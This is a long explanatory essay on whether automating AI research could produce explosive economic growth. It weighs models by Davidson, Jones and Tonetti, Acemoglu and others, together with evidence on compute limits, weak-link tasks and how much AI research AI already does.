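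With human researchers, even a value of 5 gives steady growth only while the number of researchers keeps rising, so the next question is where more researchers come from.

### Output that buys researchers

An economy that gets 10 percent richer can buy 10 percent more chips and run 10 percent more AI researchers on them, but it can't buy a larger population. Automating research would therefore restore the feedback loop between output and ideas. In the past, higher output supported more people, who produced more ideas, but this stopped when richer families began to have fewer children.

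The AI research workforce could be very large from the start. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) estimate in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that OpenAI can generate about 10 trillion tokens a day (tokens are the fragments of text that a language model reads and writes). A model produces about 500,000 tokens on a task that takes a researcher one working day, so OpenAI could run the equivalent of 20 million researchers, give or take a factor of ten. The estimate assumes that expert-level AI costs no more to run than today's models, which may be optimistic. But even if the estimate were a thousand times too high, OpenAI's human researchers would be a small minority.

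Aghion, Jones and Jones also modelled this economic loop. With Bloom's figure for the whole economy, it is too weak to produce explosive growth by itself. If machines do all general research and their number rises by 1 percent, productivity rises by 0.32 percent. Higher productivity makes further investment worthwhile, so output eventually rises by more, about 0.53 percent if workers receive 60 percent of income (0.32 ÷ 0.6). This extra output can pay for only 0.53 percent more machines, so the next round is about half the size of the last.

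Unlike other research, research on chips and AI software improves the AI workers as well as the economy that pays for them.

### The condition for an explosion

*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) combines all these loops in one model. Davidson also set the 30 percent threshold for explosive growth.

The AI workforce in such a model grows in three ways: the economy buys more chips, the chips get better, or the software needs fewer of them. Suppose the workforce grows by 1 percent, and let f be the automation share in each sector. If machines do a fraction fS of software research, effort there rises by fS percent, and with returns of 1 the software improves by fS percent. Chips improve by 5fH percent, where fH is the automation share in hardware research. Better technology in general adds 0.53fA percent to output, and extra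 workers in ordinary production add fY percent. The economy spends the extra output partly on chips, so the chip stock grows at the same rate as output. Adding everything up gives the next percentage increase in the AI workforce, and growth explodes if that exceeds the 1 percent at the start:

fS + 5fH + 0.53fA + fY > 1

The condition can hold in quite different economies.

| Automation share | Sum | Result in the model |
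|---|---|---|
| 13% in every sector | 0.98 | roughly at the threshold |
| Software research 100%, nothing elsewhere | 1.00 | exactly at the threshold |
| Software research 100%, 5% elsewhere | 1.33 | singularity in about 6 years |
| 15% in every sector | 1.13 | singularity in about 16 years |
| 20% in every sector | 1.51 | singularity in about 9 years |

In the case with 5 percent elsewhere, the small shares add 0.25 through hardware, 0.03 through general research and 0.05 through production. Each 1 percent increase in the AI workforce then leads to another increase of 1.33 percent, which leads to a further 1.77 percent.

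The scenario with a sum of 1.33 reaches infinity three years before the one with a sum of 1.51. The sum determines whether growth explodes, but the date also depends on how fast each loop is already running. Better software has cut the computing needed to train a model to a given standard by about two-thirds a year since 2012, so an explosion that relies mostly on software presumably starts sooner.

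Automation would also speed up growth before reaching the threshold. In *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, a column for general readers, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues calculate that automating 8 percent of tasks would double the economy's long-run growth rate, and that automating 13 percent would make growth explosive. A forecaster who extrapolated in a straight line from the first 8 percent would badly underestimate what came next.

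According to that column, the model's main simplification is to combine tasks so that a slow human task never holds back the rest. Davidson and colleagues think such bottlenecks matter, but they find that automation can overcome them if it spreads to new tasks fast enough.

### How long each round takes

The figure of six years to infinity describes how an equation behaves, as does Roodman's median date of 2047 for world output to become infinite. The equations leave out some facts, including the time it takes to train a model. They assume that every improvement speeds up research immediately, but a lab has to train a new model before that model can do any research.

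Ord calls the time for one trip round the loop the generation time. He proves that growth can reach infinity only if the generation time shrinks towards zero fast enough for infinitely many rounds to fit into a finite period. In an example the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff gave in 1985, AI researchers take two years to double the speed of computers. They then run twice as fast themselves, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on. All the doublings fit into four years. But if the rounds took 1 year, then 1/2, then 1/3, then 1/4, their total length would grow without limit, and the result would not become infinite by any finite date, however large the gain in each round.

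With β at −0.5, the equation makes S infinite at period 2 in continuous time. If each round takes one full period instead, S goes from 1 to 2 to 4.8, and reaches about 740 after five rounds. Ord finds that growth of this type is typically doubly exponential, which means that the number of digits in S grows exponentially. This is still far faster than any growth in economic history. His argument rules out the singularity unless cycles can become arbitrarily short, but it allows growth well above 30 percent a year.

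Chan and colleagues note that the largest training runs now take three months or more. Labs can shorten the cycle by training an existing model further or by finding ways to train faster, but nobody has good evidence on how much shorter it can get. A chip factory has a much longer cycle, so the six-year scenario depends heavily on its software loop.

### What the inputs rest on

In the case with 13 percent everywhere, hardware research supplies 0.65 of the total of 0.98. The surprisingly low threshold is therefore mostly a result about chips, and it assumes that machines would find chip research as rewarding as people did from 1971 to 2014. If they found it half as rewarding, the coefficient would drop from 5 to 2.5 and the threshold would rise from 13 percent to 20. (The column for general readers says that automating a hardware research task counts about ten times as much as automating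 one in final production. The coefficients in the formula make it five.)

The evidence for the software coefficient of 1 is weaker. Davidson and colleagues take their returns to research from Bloom's paper and from *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024), by Anson Ho and colleagues. The latter covers progress only since 2012, while the record for chips starts in 1971. Later work by Ho and Parker Whitfill, which Chan and colleagues use, has central estimates between 1.2 and 1.9 for three areas of AI research. With those values, software research could cause an explosion by itself once machines did 53 to 83 percent of it.

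These estimates have wide 90 percent ranges of 0.7 to 2.1, 0.4 to 2.7 and 1.1 to 3.2, and two of the three include values at which progress fizzles. Ho and Whitfill also measured research effort by counting the people who had published in each field. If neighbouring fields contributed ideas and grew at a different rate, the estimates are wrong, and nobody knows whether they are too high or too low.

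Chan and colleagues calculate what would happen after full automation if λ and d took their average values of 1.40 and 1.01. Each doubling of software quality would raise the growth rate by 31 percent, so the next doubling would take 76 percent as long. Training efficiency now doubles about every 4.5 months. Starting from that pace, nine doublings would take about 17 months. AI would then be progressing more than ten times as fast as today, making a year's worth of progress at today's pace in about five weeks.

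A λ of 1.40 is hard to believe, though. It means that doubling the number of researchers makes research 2.6 times as fast, as if they never duplicated any work and also made each other more productive. If λ is 1 and the returns to research (r) stay at 1.39, the acceleration is gentler, and the tenfold speed-up takes about 23 months. That is still very fast, but it depends on r being about 1.4.

The true value may be lower than estimated, because the data come from years in which labs used rapidly growing amounts of compute, and some of the gains that Ho and Whitfill credit to research may have been possible only because of that growth. It may also be higher, because the estimates mostly leave out improvements made after a model's main training run. Chan and colleagues mention both problems. Their group includes Davidson and Korinek, two of the four people behind the explosion condition, so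 its favourable reading of the evidence isn't an independent check on the reading by those four.

### Whether experiments would run out of compute

The strongest objection to an explosion from software alone is that AI researchers need computers both to think and to test their ideas by training models. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) estimates that about 90 percent of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went on experiments and 10 percent on the final training of its products. If a lab had a hundred times as many researchers but the same number of chips, each researcher could run one-hundredth as many experiments.

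The extra researchers' progress would depend on the elasticity of substitution between research labour and experiments. If the elasticity is above one, they can make up for scarce chips by thinking harder, choosing better experiments and running smaller ones. If it is well below one, their progress will be limited mostly by the supply of chips.

Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to estimate this elasticity in 2025 from changes in the relative prices of labour and compute. The limited data suggest that software alone might produce an explosion if small experiments reveal what will work at large scale, but can't if useful experiments must grow in step with the largest training runs. More efficient algorithms don't remove that constraint by themselves, because they reduce the compute needed for experiments and for large training runs in the same proportion.

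Hans Gundlach and colleagues estimated in 2025 that algorithmic progress has been faster for large models, at about 2.5 times a year, than for small ones, at 1.5 times. Cunningham and colleagues use an extreme example to show why this matters. Let A be the quality of the algorithms, T the compute for training, and let capability equal T multiplied by whichever of A and T is smaller. With T at 10, raising A from 5 to 10 doubles capability from 50 to 100, but raising A from 10 to 1,000 adds nothing because there isn't enough compute to use the better algorithms. In that case, a hundred million AI researchers could invent much better algorithms that no existing data centre was big enough to use.

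A good reply to this is that labs have been adding compute very quickly, so they have had much more reason to look for methods that pay off at large scale than for methods that suit a fixed supply. Researchers who couldn't get more chips might look for the second kind and find some, though no leading lab has tried working this way.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) provides some evidence from inside a lab. In the week after OpenAI restricted experiments with its new Astra model for security reasons, the share of chips working on Astra-class models fell by 59 percent, but researchers found other uses for about 85 percent of the freed capacity. If they had run out of things to test, they would have left the chips idle, so compute seems to be scarce at OpenAI. However, the episode can't show how much less the replacement experiments were worth.

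Other evidence points the opposite way. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run coding agents (AI systems that work through a coding task in many steps) had grown a hundredfold in six months. Those chips could have run experiments instead, so OpenAI evidently thought additional AI labour was the better use. However, the share started very low, and the first few agents are bound to be more useful than the millionth.

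Cunningham and colleagues call the estimates of substitutability inconclusive, and Chan and colleagues call the evidence on compute mixed. A lab could get a much better answer by randomly giving some teams extra researchers and others extra chips and comparing the results. Cunningham and colleagues suggest asking research managers as a cheaper substitute.

The compute problem also looks smaller if the supply of chips can grow. The world's stock of AI computing capacity has doubled about every seven months since 2022, and a lab whose models earn more can buy more of it. Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* gives the software loop about a 50 percent chance of sustaining an acceleration by itself, compared with 65 percent for research on better chips and 80 percent for building more of them. These are judgements by a research group where Davidson works.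 The order makes sense because research on chips has such high returns, but the two chip loops are also slower because they require new factories and power supplies.

### Faster AI without a faster economy

AI research might also accelerate without speeding up the rest of the economy. Machines learn fastest where a computer can check the answer, as in mathematics, programming and the tuning of algorithms. Cunningham and colleagues therefore distinguish "narrow" capabilities, which help to improve algorithms, from "broad" ones, which raise economic output. The loop requires only narrow capabilities. A lab's systems could redesign their own training every week and still be unable to run a hospital ward, because data on running one is scarce and slow to collect.

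Even within AI research, the acceleration could be brief. Suppose training a model consists of two processes that each cost $50 million, and AI is good at improving only one of them. If AI makes that process a hundred times cheaper, the total falls from $100 million to $50.5 million. Efficiency has nearly doubled, but further progress on the same process can save at most another $500,000. Some parts of the work also have a limit on how much they can improve. For example, code that already uses half of a chip's theoretical speed can't become more than twice as fast.

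Success in narrow fields may still spread to other fields. A system searching for a better benchmark score could come across a method that lets models learn from far fewer examples, which would be useful almost everywhere.

### How much AI research AI already does

According to Chan and colleagues, Anthropic estimates that its AI model, Claude, led 26 percent of its research and development work in August 2026, up from 1 percent in March. "Led" means that Claude did the work itself with only high-level human supervision. The estimate uses ratings from Anthropic's own models, which is a reason for caution, but errors in the ratings alone are unlikely to explain such a large change in five months.

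In the explosion condition, fS is a share of tasks weighted by their economic importance, so the 26 percent is not quite the same measure. If we use it as fS anyway, it contributes 0.26 to the sum, and the other sectors would need automation shares of about 11 percent to bring the sum to one. AI in chip research is worth watching closely because an automation share of just over 5 percent there would add as much to the sum as the work Claude now leads at Anthropic would if every lab automated the same share.

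OpenAI instead measures its use of AI in workdays. By mid-August 2026, its research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday, and the median researcher used more than $600 worth of AI a day at public prices. OpenAI says it has reached its goal of an automated "research intern" that can carry out well-defined tasks of a few days under human direction, and it aims to have an automated researcher by March 2028. People still choose the priorities and judge which results to pursue. High-level planning was a minimal part of the agents' output, and more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention.

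Tests outside daily work show a similar rise. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that AI systems' scores on a benchmark for reproducing published research results rose from about 20 percent in 2024 to near-perfect fifteen months later. In a comparison of research decisions in the same report, Claude Mythos Preview made better choices than human researchers 64 percent of the time in April 2026.

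All these figures measure what AI contributes to research, but its effect on the pace of research is much smaller. Anthropic's engineers merged about eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Staff who answered a survey for the release of Mythos Preview thought they were about four times as productive. Yet Anthropic's risk report of August 2026 says that AI makes its research significantly faster but probably not twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). One reason is that people have to check the code. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human review has become the constraint.

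The surveys are also small. In February 2026, Anthropic was deciding whether its model could easily replace entry-level researchers, and most of the formal tests had already become too easy for the model. *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, found that the company's judgement rested mainly on the answers of 16 employees.

Cunningham and colleagues use the survey figure to check whether AI progress already sustains its own acceleration. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Historically, the index has risen about 6.5 points each time the combined effect of compute and algorithms grew by a factor of 2.7. If returns to research are 1, the acceleration sustains itself when each extra point makes research at least 15 percent more productive (1 ÷ 6.5). Claude Opus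 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would meet this threshold if switching from Opus 4.7 to 4.8 made its research at least 15 percent more productive.

Claude gained 16 points between February 2025 and the release of Opus 4.8. If research became four times as productive over that period, each point corresponded to a productivity gain of about 9 percent, well below 15 percent. If research became at most twice as productive, as the August risk report suggests, each point corresponded to a gain of no more than about 4 percent.

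This is somewhat reassuring, but the margin depends on two weak estimates. If returns to research were 1.9, the top of Ho and Whitfill's range, the threshold would be 8 percent, and the survey's estimate of 9 percent a point would be enough for the loop to sustain itself.

The average also doesn't show whether the value of a point has changed recently. If the whole fourfold gain came during the last eight of the 16 points, each of those was worth 19 percent, and we have already passed the 15 percent threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the value of a point has been rising. To measure it, they would need to know, among other things, what share of research spending goes to running AI systems, and they could find no data on that.

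## Why unautomated tasks could hold growth back

In most production, a slow human task can hold back the rest, but the explosion condition adds up what automation contributes in each sector as if this never happened. In slides for a May 2026 talk, Charles Jones divides the iPhone business into five steps: design, manufacturing, marketing, retail and customer service. If Apple's designers became infinitely productive, the company could design a new model every day, but its factories and shops could handle no more phones than before. Manufacturing and retail would be weak links, essential tasks that improve slowly and so limit total output.

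Suppose each of the five steps accounts for a fifth of the cost, and the elasticity of substitution between them, σ, is 0.3. Infinitely productive designers would then raise output by 10 percent. If manufacturing, marketing and retail became infinitely productive too, output would only double. Output could grow without limit only if the fifth step also became infinitely productive. Nearly all of the gain comes with the last step, which is the main reason some economists expect very capable AI to have small effects for a long time.

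The idea is associated with O-rings, the rubber seals that became brittle in the cold and destroyed the space shuttle *Challenger* in 1986. The economist Michael Kremer named a 1993 model of development after them, as Conversable Economist recounts.

### What infinitely good software would be worth

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, calculate what would happen if AI became infinitely good at some tasks while nothing else changed. They sort the economy's tasks into two groups. Let M be the output of the tasks that AI takes over and N the output of all the others, with a and b for the importance of each group:

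Y^((σ−1)/σ) = a × N^((σ−1)/σ) + b × M^((σ−1)/σ)

If σ is below one, the exponent is negative. The second term therefore shrinks to zero as M goes to infinity, and N alone determines how high output can go. In a competitive economy, each term's share of the sum equals that group's share of total cost. Taking away a group with cost share s leaves 1 − s of the sum, and solving for output gives

new output / old output = (1/(1−s))^(σ/(1−σ))

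Software makes up about 2 percent of US GDP. With σ at 0.3, infinitely good software would make the economy only 0.9 percent richer. Workers receive about two-thirds of income, so if AI did half of all labour without limit (Jones and Tonetti have cognitive work in mind), s would be one-third and output would rise by 19 percent. They print 18, apparently from rounding down. Doing the same for 95 percent of tasks would raise output 3.6-fold. These results change a great deal with σ:

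| Tasks that AI does without limit | σ = 0.25 | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software (s = 2%) | × 1.007 | × 1.009 | × 1.02 | × 1.06 |
| Half of all labour (s = 1/3) | × 1.14 | × 1.19 | × 1.50 | × 3.38 |
| 95 percent of tasks (s = 95%) | × 2.7 | × 3.6 | × 20 | × 8,000 |

At σ = 1 no task is essential any more, and infinitely good software alone would make output infinite. (Conversable Economist also reports a gain of 19 percent, from Jones's essay, but for replacing half of *all* inputs. By the formula, that fits an elasticity of 0.2.)

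Jones and Tonetti set the elasticity between tasks at 0.3 for two reasons. First, estimates of the elasticity between capital and labour are almost always below one. A review of many studies puts it at 0.3, and two recent papers put it at 0.4 to 0.5 and 0.5 to 0.7. Second, the elasticity between tasks should be lower than these estimates, because they also reflect firms' freedom to hand tasks over to machines.

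Their other reason is what happened to computers. A chip now has 50 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s, yet the share of US business income that goes to the owners of computers and other information technology fell from about 4.3 percent in the late 1990s to 3.0 percent. As with the bakery's mixing machines, a falling share points to an elasticity below one. Jones illustrates this in the abstract of *A.I. and Our Economic Future*: computers invert matrices very quickly, but people still have to decide which matrix to invert. The falling share is good evidence about the computers of the past 25 years, but weaker evidence about a machine that could also choose the matrix.

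The small numbers in the table understate the gain, though. An economy that spends 2 percent of its income on software, and then gets it free, could make everything it made before with 2 percent of its resources left over, so it should gain at least 2 percent. The formula gives only 0.9 percent because it holds the output of all other tasks fixed, which means the programmers who lose their work do nothing else.

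If the freed workers and machines could all move to the remaining tasks, and were just as good at them, output would rise by a further factor of 1/(1−s). At σ = 0.3, the gain would then be 2.9 percent for software, 78 percent for half of all labour, and 72-fold for 95 percent of tasks. Few accountants would make good roofers, so the gains over a few years would probably be well below these figures. But over decades people retrain and their children choose other jobs, so the 19 percent figure is best read as a short-run effect and a poor guide to the eventual gain from automating cognitive work.

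### How Jones and Tonetti measured automation

Long-run growth depends on how quickly machines take over new tasks, but no statistical agency records this. Jones and Tonetti considered hiring research assistants to search the literature on each industry, but instead used ChatGPT's Deep Research, a tool that searches for sources and writes reports. For each sector, it listed 100 or more essential tasks that existed in 1950 and that people could in principle do. It then estimated how far machines had taken over each task in each decade.

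By this measure, machines did 33 percent of the tasks in US private business in 1950, 55 percent in 1975, 72 percent in 2000 and 81 percent in 2023. Each year they took over about 1.7 percent of the tasks that people still did. People now do 19 percent of the tasks but receive 58 percent of the income, as one would expect if the scarce links are the valuable ones.

Jones and Tonetti combine these estimates with official data on output, capital and labour, and assume that firms tend to automate the tasks with the highest labour costs. They find that machines have improved at their tasks at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people have at theirs. If firms had automated no more tasks after 1950, TFP growth since then would have been 87 percent lower, even if machines had kept improving at the tasks they already did. Most of the growth came from moving tasks from people to machines,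 which improve faster.

They call the use of ChatGPT to estimate the rate of automation their "heroic measurement". If the true rate were half that estimate, the machines' advantage would fall from 3.6 points a year to 0.1, and the historical argument would almost disappear. The choice of σ matters less here, although the share of TFP growth that would have been lost without new automation ranges from 57 percent at σ = 0.1 to 134 percent at σ = 0.5, where TFP would have fallen. The estimated advantage across sectors also changed between drafts, from 5 points or more in the February abstract in Marginal Revolution's *Past Automation and Future A.I* (2026) to 3 or more in the March version.

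### Two simulations of the future

Jones and Tonetti then simulate how the process continues, assuming two speeds of machine improvement. Their model has the same loop between output and ideas as the explosion models, but it also includes weak links.

In the first simulation, machines keep their historical advantage of 3.6 points a year. Growth rises from 2 percent to only 2.5 percent by 2075, and income per person in 2060 is 13 percent above the old trend. In the second, all machines improve as fast as those in the computer industry, which had an advantage of 9.5 points. Growth passes 6 percent by 2030 and nears 10 percent by 2040. Income becomes infinite shortly before 2060 unless humans must always do some essential tasks.

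Those figures come from a March 2026 draft marked with the warning that "the numbers may change". In the May slides, the slow case is slightly faster, with growth of 2.6 percent and income 15 percent above trend at the same points. The fast case now reaches 13 percent growth by 2040. These revisions don't change the general picture, but the decimals don't mean much.

The fast case is harder to apply to the American economy because it starts at 4.2 percent growth, the rate an economy would already have reached if its machines had always improved like computers. The simulation shows where such an economy would go, but it leaves out the years the slower-growing American economy would need to catch up.

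The slow case is also less tame than it looks. Jones and Tonetti summarise the strength of the loop in a number Φ, which is approximately

Φ ≈ (p + x/(1−σ)) / g

Here p is the rate at which people get better at their own tasks, x is the fraction of the remaining human tasks that machines take over each year, and g is the economy's initial growth rate. Growth eventually settles at a steady rate if Φ is below one and explodes if Φ is above one. The slow case has a Φ of 0.95, so its growth rate eventually settles at 19 percent a year, but only after far more than a century.

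With p at 0.5 percent, x at 1.7 percent and g at 3 percent, the approximation gives a Φ of about 0.9 for σ = 0.2 and 1.3 for σ = 0.5. Both values of σ are within the range of published estimates of the elasticity between capital and labour, so we cannot tell from the model whether continuing past trends would lead to an explosion in the very long run. The model gives much stronger support to the claim that weak links would make the acceleration slow, since even the fast case, with a Φ of about 2, takes some 40 years to explode.

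### Baumol's cost disease

Both simulations have a version in which machines can never do 3 percent of tasks. Jones and Tonetti suggest that people may keep doing some kinds of work for decades at least, such as running a kindergarten classroom or caring for a confused dementia patient at night. In the slow case, this version and the explosive one look the same for the next 75 years. Growth then takes off in the explosive version, while in the other it eventually falls to 0.5 percent a year, which doubles income every 139 years. That is the rate at which Jones and Tonetti assume people get better at their work.

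Economists call this mechanism Baumol's cost disease, after William Baumol. A barber takes about as long to cut hair as in 1950, but his pay has to keep up with other jobs or he would leave, so haircuts become more expensive relative to things that machines make. As people spend a growing share of their income on haircuts, the slow productivity growth of barbers has a larger effect on the growth of the whole economy.

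Suppose an economy spends half its income on phones and half on haircuts. Productivity rises 10 percent a year in phones but never in haircuts, and σ is again 0.3. The economy initially grows 5 percent a year. After 25 years, phones are so cheap that they take only 16 percent of spending, and growth has fallen to 1.6 percent. After 50 years, growth is 0.3 percent, even though productivity in phones is still rising 10 percent a year.

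"Disease" is a loose term here, since everybody in the example can afford far more phones and at least as many haircuts. The effect on measured growth is the same whether machines can't do the remaining tasks or people insist on having humans do them, as parents might with a kindergarten teacher.

### Acemoglu's multiplication

The best-known low estimate comes from *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), which doesn't use a weak-link model. Acemoglu multiplies the share of the economy's tasks that AI will affect within ten years by the average cost saving on those tasks. With a share of about 4.6 percent and a saving of about 14 percent, he gets a rise in TFP of about 0.66 percent over the decade, or less than 0.1 percentage points a year. Jones and Tonetti note that Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel questioned some of these inputs and got 0.7 points a year, about ten times as much.

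The multiplication is sound for small changes. If AI makes a twentieth of the economy's work 14 percent cheaper, the economy saves roughly 0.7 percent. But the inputs describe the AI of 2023. About 20 percent of work was open to language models and similar tools, according to an estimate from the time of GPT-4, and Acemoglu assumed that firms would find it worthwhile to automate 23 percent of that within the decade. The 14 percent saving came from experiments in which AI helped people write documents or answer customers.

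Later progress has had the largest effect on the share of tasks AI can do. In 2023 AI models answered questions, and agents now carry out well-defined research tasks that take a few days. Korinek and colleagues assume that AI can do 20 percent of work in their modest scenario and 50 percent in their extreme one. If firms used AI for all of that work and saved the same 14 percent, TFP would gain about 0.3 points a year over a decade in the modest scenario and about 0.7 in the extreme one.

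The saving has probably changed too, because an agent that finishes a task alone saves more than an assistant that speeds up a person, but there is no equally good average for the new saving. If it were 40 percent, the extreme scenario would give about 1.8 points a year. Acemoglu would dispute the larger shares, since in July 2026 he still expected AI to fully take over less than 5 percent of work in ten years. His calculation also leaves out any effect AI might have on research, which is the starting point of the argument for explosive growth.

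### Aiming research at the bottlenecks

In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, Coey (2026) complains that nothing in Jones and Tonetti's model is particularly about AI, and that a growth economist would have recognised all its parts ten years ago. Coey's most interesting objection is that the model has a single stock of ideas, and each addition to it improves machines at every task by a fixed pattern, whereas real companies can choose what to work on. If nurses' time limits how many patients a hospital can treat, a robot that lifts patients is worth more than another improvement in billing software, and investors will fund the robot.

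Firms have always had an incentive to work on bottlenecks, because they gain most from relieving their scarcest input. The 1.7 percent a year that ChatGPT found therefore already reflects those efforts. Jones's slides mention self-driving cars, which are still spreading more than 20 years after a 2005 desert race for driverless vehicles, even though the reward for replacing drivers was enormous throughout. Aiming research at a bottleneck helps more if the task was neglected than if it is hard.

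Coey also suggests treating AI as a new kind of worker. A task's output would then be the sum of what machines, people and digital workers contribute, and investment would increase the number of digital workers just as it now increases the number of machines. This addresses the main limit on growth in the model, the supply of people, which grows only about 1 percent a year.

Adding digital workers changes less than it seems to, however. In Jones and Tonetti's model, a machine can already fully replace a person at any task it does well enough, and investment can already multiply machines. A digital worker changes the result only if it is good at tasks that ordinary machines do very badly. The proposal therefore amounts to a claim that the last tasks will be automated sooner than the historical pattern implies. That may well be true, but the new term in the equation isn't evidence for it.

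Coey also suggests that AI could raise growth even if some tasks stay human forever, by making people faster at the tasks that limit growth. In the model, either a person or a machine does each task, but in practice people often work with AI. Jones and Tonetti assume that people improve by 0.5 percent a year, a number they chose "via introspection". If AI raised that to 3 percent, growth in the version of the model where some tasks are never automated would eventually be 3 percent as well.

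Coey concedes that extensions are much easier to propose than to build, and quotes a saying among economists that it takes a model to beat a model.

The blogger behind Bayesian Investor, who heard Jones speak in the summer of 2026, accepts the model but rejects its inputs. The blogger expects growth of at least 30 percent by 2040, compared with 13 percent in Jones's fast case, because robots should be able to do general labour about as well as a typical person by around 2030. Jones and Tonetti's data end between 2017 and 2023, depending on the sector, which is too early to show much effect from systems that apply what they learn on one task to others. The blogger also expects that by about 2030 AI will do better than people at whichever tasks like kindergarten teaching and dementia care are needed for growth.

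The blog gives little evidence for this date. It cites METR's finding that AI can complete increasingly long tasks, mostly in software, and asserts without support that the trend carries over to physical work. The blog also argues that the elasticity stops mattering once the weak links are no longer human labour. That can't be quite right, since the blog also predicts that other weak links, such as energy, will limit growth after 2030, and the elasticity would determine how much they limit it. Conversable Economist makes a similar point about land and natural resources, which AI cannot create. But the blog is right that the disagreement is about the date, because Jones and Tonetti's equations also produce very fast growth if human-level robots are assumed to arrive in 2030.

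### How fast the last human tasks would have to go

In the model by Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, too, an explosion occurs despite bottlenecks if automation spreads fast enough. The required speed can be calculated from Jones and Tonetti's equations.

As long as capital's share of income is steady, and leaving aside other sources of productivity, income per person in their model grows at the rate

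p + x/(1−σ)

where x is again the fraction of the remaining human tasks that machines take over in a year. The second term is there because the same people crowd into fewer tasks, so each of those tasks gets more labour and the weakest links become stronger. With σ at 0.3, income rises about 2.7-fold each time the human share of tasks halves. At today's 1.7 percent a year, a halving takes about 41 years.

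For growth at some high rate G, the condition is therefore

x ≥ (1−σ) × (G − p)

Growth of 30 percent a year is 26 percent when compounded continuously, so x would have to be about 18 percent. Machines would then have to take over half of the remaining human tasks at intervals of just under four years. The share of tasks done by people would fall from 19 percent now to about 3 percent within ten years. If σ were 0.5, halving that share every five and a half years would be enough.

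If the halvings come at a steady pace, growth is steady too, even if it is fast. For growth to keep accelerating, each halving has to take less time than the one before. If each took half as long as the last, like the doublings in Solomonoff's example, people would have no tasks left by a finite date and the model's output would be infinite. If the halvings stopped with 3 percent of tasks left to people, growth would fall back to p, no matter how quickly automation had reached that point.

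The fastest sectors that Jones and Tonetti measured, software and computers, automated a little over 4 percent of their human tasks a year. An x of 18 percent across the whole economy would be unprecedented, but so would a technology that could do any cognitive task. Restrepo (2025) concludes that with such a technology, the economy would eventually automate all the work essential to growth, leaving people at most some of the nonessential work. This result describes where the economy ends up as computing power expands, not how long it would take to automate the last few percent of tasks. x could also be high in offices and close to zero on building sites, in which case the unautomated work on building sites would limit growth.

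### Agents that cannot yet run a firm

Estimates of automation are usually based on whether a machine can do a task. In *The Economics of Intelligence*, Imas, Koh and Legg (2026) also consider whether many machines can do a job together. All three work at Google DeepMind, which Shane Legg co-founded. The essay starts from a puzzle that Imas describes in a post introducing it. The abilities of AI agents have grown exponentially, but the broader economy seems almost unchanged. He thinks part of the reason is that a single agent is the wrong thing to look at, since markets consist of competing organisations.

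They therefore separate two abilities. Competence is skill at particular kinds of work, such as coding or mathematics, and coordination is agents' ability to cooperate. An AI can be far above human level in one but not the other, and they call a system superintelligent only if it is far above human level in both. Most benchmarks measure only competence.

According to 新智元's *0裁员，专家工资先降30%！DeepMind联创推演AI第一刀* (2026), a Chinese news report, researchers tested 100 people in six fields, including mathematics, verbal reasoning and economics. A person's score in one field barely predicted their score in another. Pairs with complementary strengths did 32 percent better than random pairs. A firm can exploit such differences by giving each person the work they are best at, but identical copies of one AI model have no such differences. In the researchers' model, the best size for a firm made up only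 of AI is about seven copies.

That number is only a rough guide, because it comes from a model with particular assumptions, and a developer could train agents to specialise or mix models from different companies. But the difficulty of coordinating copies still matters for the research loop. The estimate that OpenAI could run the equivalent of 20 million researchers is based on how much work each could do alone. If adding an eighth copy to a team makes the team worse, 20 million copies amount to about three million small teams, and somebody still has to assign their work and combine the results. For now a person usually does this, which makes coordination another weak link.

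Coordination would be an unusually important bottleneck to remove. The economist Ronald Coase explained the size of firms by the cost of organising work inside them. A company grows until it becomes cheaper to buy the next service from outside. Imas expects that AI agents which cooperate well enough could remove this limit, and the Chinese report describes the extreme case, in which one giant firm staffed entirely by AI takes over a large market. Individual agents could therefore improve for years with little effect on output, and the economy could then change quickly when they learn to work together. Imas advises tracking coordination more closely, and he expects the effects to appear in wages before employment or market structure.

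## How fast machines, factories and energy supply could multiply

Even AI agents that cooperated perfectly would need factories, power stations and raw materials to make physical goods. If machines could do physical work too, they could produce all of these, and more machines, so the workforce could grow faster than the human population. Growth would then depend on how much of the output went into new machines and how much machinery it took to produce a dollar of output.

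### What saving can achieve

Take an economy with $300 of machines and buildings that produces $100 of output a year. If people save and invest $20 of that while 5 percent of the capital wears out, the economy gains $20 of capital and loses $15. Its capital grows by $5, or 1.7 percent. In general,

growth = s/v − δ

where s is the share of output that people save, v is the capital-output ratio (3 in the example) and δ is the share of capital that wears out each year.

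In today's economy, growth from this source fades because doubling the number of machines without adding workers less than doubles output. As machines accumulate, v rises until saving is only enough to replace those that wear out. If machines did all the work, doubling them would double output and v would stay the same. Output could then keep growing at this rate until materials or energy ran short.

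| Capital needed per $1 of yearly output | Saving 20% | Saving 50% | Saving 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| $3 | 1.7% | 11.7% | 28.3% |
| $2 | 5% | 20% | 45% |
| $1 | 15% | 45% | 95% |

If the capital stock is worth three times annual output, even an economy that consumed nothing would grow slightly less than the 30 percent a year that defines explosive growth. Very fast growth therefore requires cheaper or more productive machines as well as more saving. Some of the productivity gains are easy to get. For example, a factory that runs three shifts instead of one can produce up to three times as much in the same building.

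### Machine workers that keep getting cheaper

An early model with cheaper machines came from Hanson, in *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence* (2001). Computer prices in the model halve every two years, which is a fall of about 35 percent a year in continuous terms. General technology improves 1 percent a year and the population grows 1.5 percent. Steady growth is then

growth = (1% + h × 1.5% + c × 34.7%) / (0.5 − c)

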